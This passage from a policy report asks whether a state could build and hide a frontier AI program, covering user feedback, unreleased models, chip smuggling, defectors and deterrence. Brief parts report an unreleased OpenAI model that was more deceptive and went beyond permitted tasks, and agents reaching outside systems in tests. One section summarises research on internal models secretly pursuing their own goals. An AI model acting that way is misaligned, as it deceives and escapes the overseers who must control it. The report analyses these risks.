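Training then makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. For example, if a user wanted only a yes or no and got a full sentence, the user's complaint gives the extra words a negative signal.

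After training on 14,000 real conversations, a model about one-fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 improved its score from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard mathematics and coding questions, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a knowledge test. A model half that size gained eight points on a chat benchmark, but its score on the hard questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports larger effects. The researchers took 1,000 criticisms from real conversations and asked two models to improve the faulty answers, with and without seeing the criticism. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, fixed 70% of the problems without the criticism and 89% with it. The smaller model went from 26% to 53%. These percentages are rough, because another AI model decided which answers counted as fixed, and its judgments on real conversations agreed only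 weakly with human ones. The experiment tested repairs to single answers, not whether training on the criticism produces a better model.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of people's feedback improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones, which are closer to the work a state would want done.

None of these studies measures how much a frontier model gains from its users, and the companies that could measure it have not published the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that developers typically discard the information in users' follow-up messages, which would mean that today's best models have gained little from it. But outsiders have no good way to check what the leading labs do with their logs. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business customers' data by default, which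 probably keeps much of those customers' most demanding work out of the training data.

Kokotajlo could therefore be right that a very capable system might have to learn from millions of customers, but there is little public evidence for this.

### What could stand in for users

#### Tasks with an automatic check

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade is probably the best substitute for users. It suits a cyber tool especially well, since ordinary customers could add very little to the training. A secret program can install a copy of the software a rival uses, let the model attack it, and reward the attempts that get in.

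Mathematics is another field where computers can do some of the grading, and OpenAI's unreleased models have done well at it. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. In May, the company shared another unreleased model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented ten results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade.

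In October, OpenAI published 722 maths manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI still needed people to do some of the checking. It wrote that correctness in the First Proof problems is "hard to establish without expert review," and warned in October that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A secret program could send a proof to mathematicians under an invented name, but it could hardly get a plan for attacking a power grid checked that way.

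#### Synthetic data

Developers also use models to write practice questions and answers, known as synthetic data. This works best when an answer can be clearly right or wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model insert errors into good answers. People who checked a sample found that the model had spoiled 92% of the answers to technical questions but only 59% of the creative writing.

Using AI judges in place of users is riskier. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real conversations in which the larger model fixed the problem only when it saw the user's criticism. A strong AI judge preferred the fixed answer in just 34% of these cases. The judge often missed mistakes the user had caught, so a program that relied on such judges could train its model to repeat them.

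#### Soldiers and officials

A state employs plenty of potential users. If a thousand officials each had one conversation a day, they would produce 14,000 conversations in two weeks, as many as Kleine Buening and colleagues used. Their questions would vary less than the public's, but that matters little if the system only has to serve soldiers and officials.

The larger problem is that each official who uses the model is another person who might talk about it. A classified program could accept that risk, but a covert one would have to limit its users to people who already knew the secret, or tell other users that it was an ordinary commercial model. Some of those users would probably notice if it was much better than the version they had at home.

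#### Other developers' users

The state could also train its models on conversations people had with other models. Kleine Buening and colleagues did this in their experiment, using 14,000 conversations from a public collection in which older OpenAI models had written the answers. China's government could ask a domestic chatbot company for far larger and more recent logs. An American agency would face more legal obstacles, but it could buy data or pay contractors to hold conversations.

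### Strong systems that nobody could buy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without offering it for general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old. Anthropic described it in a 244-page model card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. This was the first card Anthropic had published without also selling the model.

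The model did have users, though. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners that used it to look for flaws in important software. The project began with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic also pledged up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026).

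Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists several later versions, including Mythos 5 and 5.1, which went only to small groups of vetted organizations. A developer can evidently keep improving a line of models without selling them to the public. But the roughly 200 organizations with access, many of which had expert security teams, could report problems that a laboratory with no outside users would have missed. Mythos is therefore better evidence that a classified program with trusted partners could keep improving its models than that a covert program could.

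OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was also better at finishing complex tasks, and that OpenAI is still refining the underlying model for possible use in later versions of GPT-6.

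Companies can build very strong systems before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and the unreleased model behind its 722 mathematics manuscripts. These cases are weak evidence that a developer could do without releases altogether, because both companies were selling other models at the time. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the quarter when it announced Mythos Preview, presumably almost all of it from models that anyone could buy. Its sales also made its shares valuable, which helped it recruit and keep researchers.

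If the start-up Safe Superintelligence succeeds, it will be much better evidence that a developer can do without customers. It calls itself a "straight-shot" lab whose only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that it will keep every earlier system to itself. It raised about $3 billion in its first year, but outsiders know little about its progress.

### Who would find the faults

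Very rare failures are easiest to find when a model has many users. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations. If 200 testers each held 50 conversations a day, they would need almost three years to reach ten million. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily, though users might not report them all.

A secret program could have AI systems run the ten million conversations instead. That would cost fairly little, but the systems would mostly test situations someone had already thought of. The public also finds many faults that would not matter to a secret program, such as ways to get a drug recipe. The program would care more about a model that fabricates intelligence reports or exceeds its orders.

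#### The case that secret systems are more dangerous

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, make the fullest case that secrecy reduces safety. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, and they write about internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a system that it has not released. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

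1. Before a release, a company usually has several groups test the model, including specialists who try to make it misbehave. It may not test an internal model as thoroughly.
2. Safeguards often make a model less useful, and a company has less reason to pay that price when it has no customers to reassure.
3. An internal model may have access to things that no customer's model would, such as large amounts of computing power, the company's code and the training of its own successor.
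4. So developers may discover a dangerous flaw only after they have come to rely on the system.

Their worst cases are a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build the next one, and a small group that uses an internal system to gain power unnoticed. They acknowledge that much of this is speculative, because companies reveal little about their internal systems. They also say many of the same concerns would apply if companies merged with government projects.

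The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second step. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies a lower bar for models it doesn't release. A secret state program, with no users, would never have to meet the higher bar.

The same case counts somewhat against the first step, since OpenAI found the problems in its own tests. But OpenAI was comparing the model with a predecessor that customers were already using. A program that had never released anything would have less experience to draw on when deciding what to test for.

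Outsiders can also press a company to fix the problems they find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often respond once problems become visible, but that regulators get no such signals from internal use. Most of a developer's legal duties begin only at release.

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose some of their risks. In its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares, Anthropic warned that using AI to speed up its research could make its models advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. A secret program sells no shares, so its leaders could keep such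 warnings to themselves.

#### The case against release

Release can also be dangerous, because criminals and rival states can use a public model, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot get them back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction gave companies time to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. A state could reasonably argue that keeping such a model secret is even safer.

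That argument is about misuse by outsiders, and it's fairly strong for a cyber tool. It barely applies to misuse by the program's own leaders or to a model that escapes their control. OpenAI's agents reached outside systems during internal tests, so withholding a model from release doesn't ensure that it stays contained.

A state could recover some of the lost criticism by paying for it. The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, and each reviews the other's work. A secret AI program could pay two teams to build separate models and attack each other's. This would be better than having one team check itself, but it would divide the chips and nearly double the number of people who knew about the program. Both teams would also report to the same government, whose officials might not want to hear that their best system was unsafe.

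Measuring the system against its rivals would be much easier. The program could buy access to every commercial model through a front and run the same private tests on them as on its own system. It would then know how its system compared with the public frontier, without the companies learning anything about it.

### Paying without customers

Customers now pay most of the cost of building Anthropic's frontier models. The company, whose finances became public in October 2026, took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Sacra, an investor research site, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure over the same period at $18.8 billion. That left about $14 billion for staff, marketing and everything else.

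In early 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing power for every dollar of sales, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, that had fallen to 48 cents. Investors covered the earlier gap because they expected the sales to come.

Anthropic's reported loss of about $104 billion for the nine months makes the business look much worse than it is. Most of it came from an accounting rule about notes that investors can exchange for shares, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The company also planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form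 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

A state without sales or investors would have to pay for compute from its budget. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, or about $39 billion a year at that rate. The table compares this with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of military spending in 2024 and with the US government's reported intelligence spending in fiscal year 2024.

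| Budget | Size in 2024 | Share that $39 billion would take |
|---|---|---|
| US military | $997 billion | 4% |
| Chinese military | $314 billion | 13% |
| Russian military | $149 billion | 26% |
| US intelligence | $106 billion | 37% |
| British military | $82 billion | 48% |
| Iranian military | $8 billion | Five times the whole budget |

A secret program would not need to spend the full $39 billion, since some of it pays for answering customers' requests. It would also save on marketing and distribution, on which Anthropic spent 19% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. But the cost of staying at the frontier is rising quickly. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its Nvidia chips. Three months of that contract would cost nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

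Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending over many years, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, though some of the agreements are conditional. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, more than twice China's estimated military budget. Much of that serves ordinary cloud customers, so no state would have to match it. Still, even the Apollo-sized project that Berg and Ho imagined, at $244 billion a year, would cost only a third of what the four companies planned to spend, and that is more than twice what the United States spends on intelligence.

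A program small enough to hide is far cheaper. At the price of xAI's Colossus, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.5 billion, or $0.9 billion a year over four years. With $0.75 billion a year for 500 well-paid researchers and $0.1 billion for electricity, the total is a little under $2 billion a year, before buildings and guards. The American intelligence agencies could cover that with less than 2% of their budget. The bigger problem would be that a single training run on the scale of late 2026 would take such a program four years.

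Public money has the advantage of not depending on customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter and the company returned to an operating loss. A company in that position may have to put its next product ahead of long-term research. A government could fund a secret program for years without any sales. But the government would find it harder to tell when the program was failing, because there would be no customers to leave if the models fell behind, and officials might see only the program's own reports.

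A front company that sold a public model could recover much of the lost money and learn from its customers. Anthropic openly did something similar when it sold its ordinary Claude models and kept Mythos for selected partners. But to keep earning money, the front company would need a public model that could compete with the leading companies' models.

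## Which people and records would give the program away

A front company that sells a competitive public model would give outsiders little reason to suspect it. But some of its staff would know about the secret work, and the company would leave records whenever it hired people or bought equipment. People and records can also reveal what the chips are computing, which satellites usually cannot.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How a state could suppress it | How a state could fake it |
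|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and defectors | Existence, scale, capability and method | Tell few people, watch them and stop them from traveling | Send a false defector, or let a known spy see false test results |
| Whistleblowers | Existence, and often capability | Threaten prison and control the press | Let an employee find and leak a false document |
| Researchers who stop publishing | Existence, and perhaps the subject | Have them keep publishing minor work | Tell researchers in an unrelated field to stop |
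| Job notices and online profiles | Existence and subject | Recruit in person, under false job titles | Advertise jobs on a project that does not exist |
| Tenders | Small purchases and their intended use | Buy without public bidding | Ask publicly for much weaker hardware than the program has |
| Customs data | Scale | Use domestic chips, or smuggle foreign ones | Ship chips to a decoy site |
| Supplier accounts | Scale, and sometimes the use | Buy through a front | Place orders for a harmless project |
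| Prize and conference submissions | Capability and method | Forbid them | Submit results from a weaker system |

### People who talk

#### China's secret chipmaking machine

An informant can explain what a building or a purchase is for, as Pasechnik did for Biopreparat. A recent example comes from China's effort to copy the machines, made only by ASML, that print the most advanced chips. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that a Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced the extreme ultraviolet light the machines need, but had not yet made a working chip.

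The project had tight security. One former ASML engineer received an identity card with a false name, then recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei, which coordinated thousands of engineers at companies and institutes, kept its teams apart and restricted phone use on the most sensitive ones. Two people who knew about the project still told reporters who had built the machine, how well it worked and where some of the parts came from.

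Public records also contained clues. An institute in Changchun that worked on the machine's optics had offered "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers on its website. A former ASML specialist's team had filed eight patents on ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. But China was already known to want to make such machines, and neither record showed that it had a prototype. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive still said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

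The report rests on anonymous sources, and no outsider has publicly tested the machine. If the report is right, the prototype stayed out of the press for less than a year. That would have been long enough for the kind of AI program Kokotajlo describes, in which the last few months matter most. Foreign intelligence services may have known about the prototype before the press did.

#### Whistleblowers

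Spies report to a foreign government, while whistleblowers usually go to the press or to lawmakers. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a London newspaper photographs taken inside it. Experts already believed Israel had nuclear weapons, but his account suggested it had many more than they thought. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

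A reward might persuade more people to come forward. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that follow from their information. Three people shared $83 million for exposing how Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A rival state could easily match that sum, which is about 2% of the price of 100,000 chips. But a worker in a covert program would lack the court protection that lets a whistleblower at an American bank stay at home, and would have to flee.

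Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could reduce the risk by keeping the organization small. Past programs give a very rough idea of how much this would help. Los Alamos had at least three Soviet spies among about 2,000 people in a little over two years, or at least one for every 1,500 person-years. If 2,000 people knew Biopreparat's real purpose for 15 years, that was 30,000 person-years before the first important defection.

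A program of 500 people that lasts four years involves 2,000 years of work. If each year of work carries the same risk r of a serious leak:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − r)²⁰⁰⁰

This gives at least 74% at the Los Alamos rate and about 6% at the Biopreparat rate. The 6% figure is probably too low, because the West may have had informants who are still secret. The Soviet Union also let very few of its scientists travel, a restriction that would be harder to keep up for a country that wants to take part in open AI research.

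#### An Israeli language model

The clearest case of outsiders exposing a military's own language model comes from Israel. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* on March 6 that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was training a model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. +972 Magazine, which took part in the investigation, reported in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* that three security sources had confirmed the model existed.

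An officer who said he led the project had already described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024, but hardly anyone noticed. Technology companies also knew parts of the story. OpenAI had refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, the unit brought in reservists who worked at Google, Meta and Microsoft. A co-founder of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, confirmed that some of his employees had helped.

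One source told +972 Magazine that the model had learned from 100 billion words of Arabic. Even at two tokens per word, that is about 1% of the text used for Llama 3.1. The figure is weak evidence of the model's abilities, especially if Unit 8200 started with weights someone else had published. But it does suggest that the unit was building a specialized tool for analyzing intelligence rather than trying to match the leading companies.

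### Researchers who go quiet

Flyorov inferred that the Americans had a bomb program because physics papers had stopped appearing, but the same method would work less well for AI. Companies already keep their best methods to themselves, and researchers leave for start-ups that publish nothing. Suppose that 10,000 people regularly publish AI papers and 5% of them stop each year for ordinary reasons. A secret program that recruited 50 of them would raise the number who stop from 500 to 550, and an increase of that size could easily be chance.

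It would be more suspicious if several researchers stopped publishing at once than if one did. If 15 specialists in training models across distant sites stopped within a few months, a rival would have good reason to find out where they had gone. Even then, the rival would learn more about the subject of the work than about its progress.

People sometimes reveal secret work while looking for their next job. In 2013, after Snowden's leaks, researchers found code names of NSA surveillance programs in LinkedIn profiles. A code name reveals little by itself, but a profile that also lists a city, an employer and a technical skill gives analysts a place to start.

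A state can prevent much of this by letting its recruits keep their public jobs. A professor who works on the secret system three days a week can go on publishing, teaching and attending conferences. This is good cover, but it also gives foreign spies regular chances to meet the professor.

### Tenders, customs records and suppliers

#### Chinese military tenders

Even armed forces that value secrecy often publish requests for bids. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes findings from thousands of AI-related documents from the Chinese military. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. Another wanted a system for practicing cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack."

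The hardware requests were small. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, despite American export controls. A year earlier, another unit had asked for time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware, but say they cannot tell from the documents how much of it the military uses.

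They also write that, to their knowledge, companies rather than the government are building China's most capable models. The tenders fit that view and are good evidence of how the regular military uses AI. But, like the Pentagon's reliance on vendors, they are very weak evidence about whether a covert program exists, because such a program would be very unlikely to advertise for 100,000 chips.

#### The C4ADS study of restricted chips

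In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, published a study based on three kinds of records:

- Chinese procurement contracts showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months.
- Trade data revealed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
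- Company records suggested that the owners of Megaspeed, the Singapore importer in Epoch's largest group of smuggling cases, may have ties to China.

Buyers often hid the chips inside large orders for many products. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists one contract in which a state-owned institute bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for a communications management system. The stated purpose may be true, but an analyst who saw only the contract couldn't check it.

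C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named in the documents. The gap is probably enormous, as Epoch's median estimate for smuggled computing power is more than 10,000 times as large as the 56 chips, although it covers a longer period. Public contracts can show that a route exists, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many chips pass through it.

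Trade records work better for choosing whom to investigate. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year project with C4ADS that looked for illicit nuclear trade in public data. The team used machine learning to find 50 new leads in more than four million records. It also identified at least ten companies and other entities that the US government then added to an export control list while the project was still running.

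A state that makes its own chips could avoid customs records. Wasil and colleagues write that states could get around customs checks by producing chips domestically or using older ones, and could hide payments through shell companies. China has both Huawei chips and an established smuggling trade. Most other states would have to import nearly everything, so foreign customs agencies and suppliers would be much more likely to notice their programs.

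#### What suppliers know

Cloud companies know who pays for their computers and how many each customer uses, but they may know much less about what the customer is doing with them. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the access of Israel's Unit 8200 after finding that the unit had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). The recordings were on Microsoft's own servers, but the company acted because journalists had exposed the arrangement the month before.

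An intelligence agency could learn more from a supplier's records than a journalist could, because it could compare them with customs data and intercepted messages. But if a secret program rented chips from a company in its own country, a foreign agency would have to hack the supplier or recruit someone there to get the records.

### Supercomputers missing from the rankings

China's fastest supercomputers show how much can leak because researchers want credit. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, relies on operators to submit their own results. In March 2021, two Chinese machines became the first known computers to pass one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, but neither appeared on the list.

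The Next Platform, a trade publication, heard about the results in April from a contact at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that the engineers would get no recognition abroad. It reported them in October, once it had enough evidence. The teams also described work on the machines in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. That November, a conference speaker gave the speeds of both machines, and Data Center Dynamics noted that some of his information matched the published papers.

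Outsiders could work out a lot from these papers. In *New Sunway*, Lockwood estimated that one machine, often called OceanLight, had about 107,000 processors, but could say only that it might be in Qingdao. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, said in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that the machines' performance "remains a mystery" without the standard test results.

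Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese researchers had told Dongarra they were not allowed to submit results, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. China's own ranking also leaves out the exascale machines, according to Data Center Dynamics. But somebody allowed the prize papers, and The Next Platform suspected that China wanted the news to get out quietly. The case is therefore weaker evidence that outsiders can expose a supercomputer the state really wants to hide. A third Chinese machine reportedly came online without any prize submission (Tom's Hardware, *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*).

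In June 2026, a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine entered the list in first place, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it was still first in November, when China had 18 machines on the list and the United States had 163. Dongarra heard that its designers felt free to enter it because they had built it without government money, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. They disclosed the machine's capability but still have not said who made its chips.

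The ranking also showed that LineShine is not a leading AI machine. On a test that uses the less precise arithmetic common in AI, it reached 7.92 exaflops, roughly the combined top speed of 8,000 H100s. Someone who knew only that China had the world's fastest supercomputer could badly overestimate what it meant for AI.

### How long covert nuclear sites stayed hidden

Secret nuclear sites provide a longer record of what exposes a program. The dates below are approximate because states and intelligence agencies still dispute or conceal some of them.

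| Site | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment program | 1982 | Mid-1991 | 9 years | A lost war, a defector and inspectors |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | August 2002 | 2 years | An Iranian exile group named the site in public |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | September 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence agencies found it |
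| Reactor at Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | March 2007 to Israel, April 2008 to the public | 6 years | Photographs from inside the building |

Iraq hid its nuclear program while international inspectors regularly visited the country. They checked the sites Iraq had declared, and Iraq did the secret work elsewhere or in buildings they did not enter. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the inspection system largely missed the program until 1991. After the Gulf War, an Iraqi engineer defected and described magnets for enriching uranium, much like those used at Oak Ridge. Inspectors then photographed Iraqi trucks carrying the equipment away.

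American analysts had seen Syria's reactor building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. The builders had covered the reactor with false walls and a roof, and piped its cooling water underground. Photographs that Israel reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer showed the reactor's interior. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007.

Iran told inspectors about the Fordow plant only after learning that Western intelligence agencies had found it, a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced it. Those agencies had been watching the plant for some time, so the date of the public announcement overstates how long Iran kept it secret. The same may be true of Natanz.

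The opposite bias is harder to correct, because the table includes only sites that somebody found. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. Other governments had long suspected a program, but they might never have learned how many bombs it had built if South Africa had kept quiet.

A single training run at the scale of late 2026 would take an AI program with 100,000 H100e about four years, which is within the range in the table. The program would have one advantage over those in Iran and Iraq, because no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to look for secret AI work. But rivals already watch AI chips closely.

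Allison and Herzog explain that inspectors concentrate on enriching uranium and making plutonium because these need large plants or give off detectable traces. A state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Similarly, AI data centers are large, but a few people in an office can develop new training methods. Allison and Herzog also argue that detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis. Inspectors gained broader powers only after the world discovered Iraq's secret nuclear program, so the first state to hide a decisive AI program might find it easier than the second.

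### How much two signals are worth

Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change an estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a covert AI program, or odds of 1 to 9. A defector then says that a certain cloud company is a front, which the analyst thinks is five times as likely to be reported if the program exists as if it does not. Later the analyst sees a customs record of a large, unexplained chip shipment, which is four times as likely if the program exists.

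If the two signals are independent, the calculation is:

new odds = old odds × 5 × 4 = (1 ÷ 9) × 20 = 20 ÷ 9

Odds of 20 to 9 are a probability of about 69%. But suppose the defector also supplied the customs record. If he invented the story, he could have forged the record to support it, so the record might add nothing. If it adds nothing, the odds are 5 to 9, or about 36%, even though the analyst has seen the same two pieces of evidence.

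The rule also applies to missing evidence. Suppose a real program would have had an 80% chance of being discovered by now, and nobody has discovered one. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that one exists falls from 10% to about 2%. If the chance of discovery were 30%, the probability would fall only to about 7%. The failure to find a secret frontier model is therefore fairly reassuring about large programs that depend on imports, but much less so about small ones in countries that make their own chips.

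### The false alarm over Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the United States invaded in 2003, its search team found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991.

The claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed on reports, so American analysts had little chance to judge him for themselves. Other sources seemed to support him, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already called one of them a fabricator. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

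The evidence that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons included its attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Experts at the US Energy Department thought they were better suited to ordinary rockets, and the experts were right. An order for AI chips would be even easier to misread, because the same chips can serve customers or train a secret model.

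The failure of 1991 made the mistake of 2002 more likely, because analysts knew that Iraq had hidden a large program from them before and tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think that he might still have the weapons. A state with weak AI systems could bluff similarly, by leaking impressive test results or putting up a well-guarded building with very little in it.

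### Whether spies will matter more

Human sources may become more valuable as AI improves, according to Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Mulligan, a researcher at RAND, worked for the CIA from 2008 to 2014, including as a case officer, who recruits and runs foreign informants. He gives three main reasons:

1. AI makes satellite images and other technical intelligence cheap for everyone, so they give less of an advantage. An informant can still report what leaders intend or what is on a computer with no outside connection.
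2. A state can flood its communications with false information. If it generated ten fake phone calls for every important real one, a human source could help identify the real ones.
3. AI may make electronic messages less secure or easier to fake. Spies can still meet in person or leave a memory card in a paper cup on the street.

The first two reasons fit a secret AI program well. Rivals could count its cooling towers but would need a source inside to learn its test results. The program's own models could also produce convincing false results. Mulligan also thinks many AI researchers have doubts about their work, which could make them easier for rivals to recruit. Some might care more about AI's dangers than about which country wins.

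However, he also expects AI to make spying harder. Cameras, facial recognition and small drones could follow a case officer all day, and software could search old recordings for suspicious meetings. He accepts that the total supply of human intelligence might fall even as each remaining source becomes more valuable. That would be a serious loss for an agency trying to discover a covert program, because the greater value of each source doesn't help an agency that has none inside.

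AI also makes it easier to invent a source. A dishonest official could use a model to produce plausible reports for years, supported by forged documents and photographs. Mulligan proposes using AI to check informants as well, and cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he doubts it would do as well in the field. Even at 98% accuracy, such a system would be of limited use if honest sources were rare. If only 10 of 1,000 people who offered secrets were honest, and the system erred equally often on both groups, it would accept about 10 honest people and 20 liars.

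Mulligan warns that many case officers would not recognize valuable technical information about AI. He wants all of them to have basic training in AI, with experts at headquarters to help. An informant's remark that a program has halved the compute it needs could be the most important thing an agency hears that year, but a case officer who doesn't understand the remark might not write it down.

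## Whether a decisive system could be used without revealing it

A state could build a decisive system, keep it secret, and still gain little from it. A rival that doesn't know about the system has no reason to fear it, and each use gives the rival something to investigate.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union in the film has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, but has not yet told anyone. The machine works perfectly and deters nobody. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's version of the same point:

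deterrence = capability × will × belief

Belief here means the rival's belief in the state's capability and will. If it is zero, so is the deterrence.

Keeping a weapon secret can make war more likely. Mahnken (2020) warns in *Selective Disclosure* that rivals who don't know about it may be too confident of winning and attack.

But announcing the system could also provoke an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and a rival that might start a war to prevent it. In a much simpler version, the rival does better by attacking if:

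chance that the state gains the advantage × chance that it would abuse it × resulting loss > cost of attacking

Secrecy makes a rival think the state is less likely to have a decisive system. It also stops the state from reassuring the rival that it wouldn't use such a system against them, because a government can't make convincing promises about a system it denies having. If the secret gets out, the rival learns about the danger without any reassurance.

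### When states show what they have

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the other side learns of them. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a way into the enemy's computers may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw.

Most earlier scholars thought states would nearly always hide such capabilities. Green and Long expect states to reveal some of them during long peacetime rivalries, depending on whether the state has other ways to get the same effect and how easily the rival could respond. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Green and Long.

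| Does the state have another way to get the effect? | Can the rival counter it quickly? | What the theory predicts | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Hide it | The only known flaw in a rival's command network |
| No | No | Could go either way | A method for finding a rival's submarines |
| Yes | Yes | Could go either way | One of hundreds of flaws that a model has found |
| Yes | No | Reveal it | Faster analysis of satellite images |

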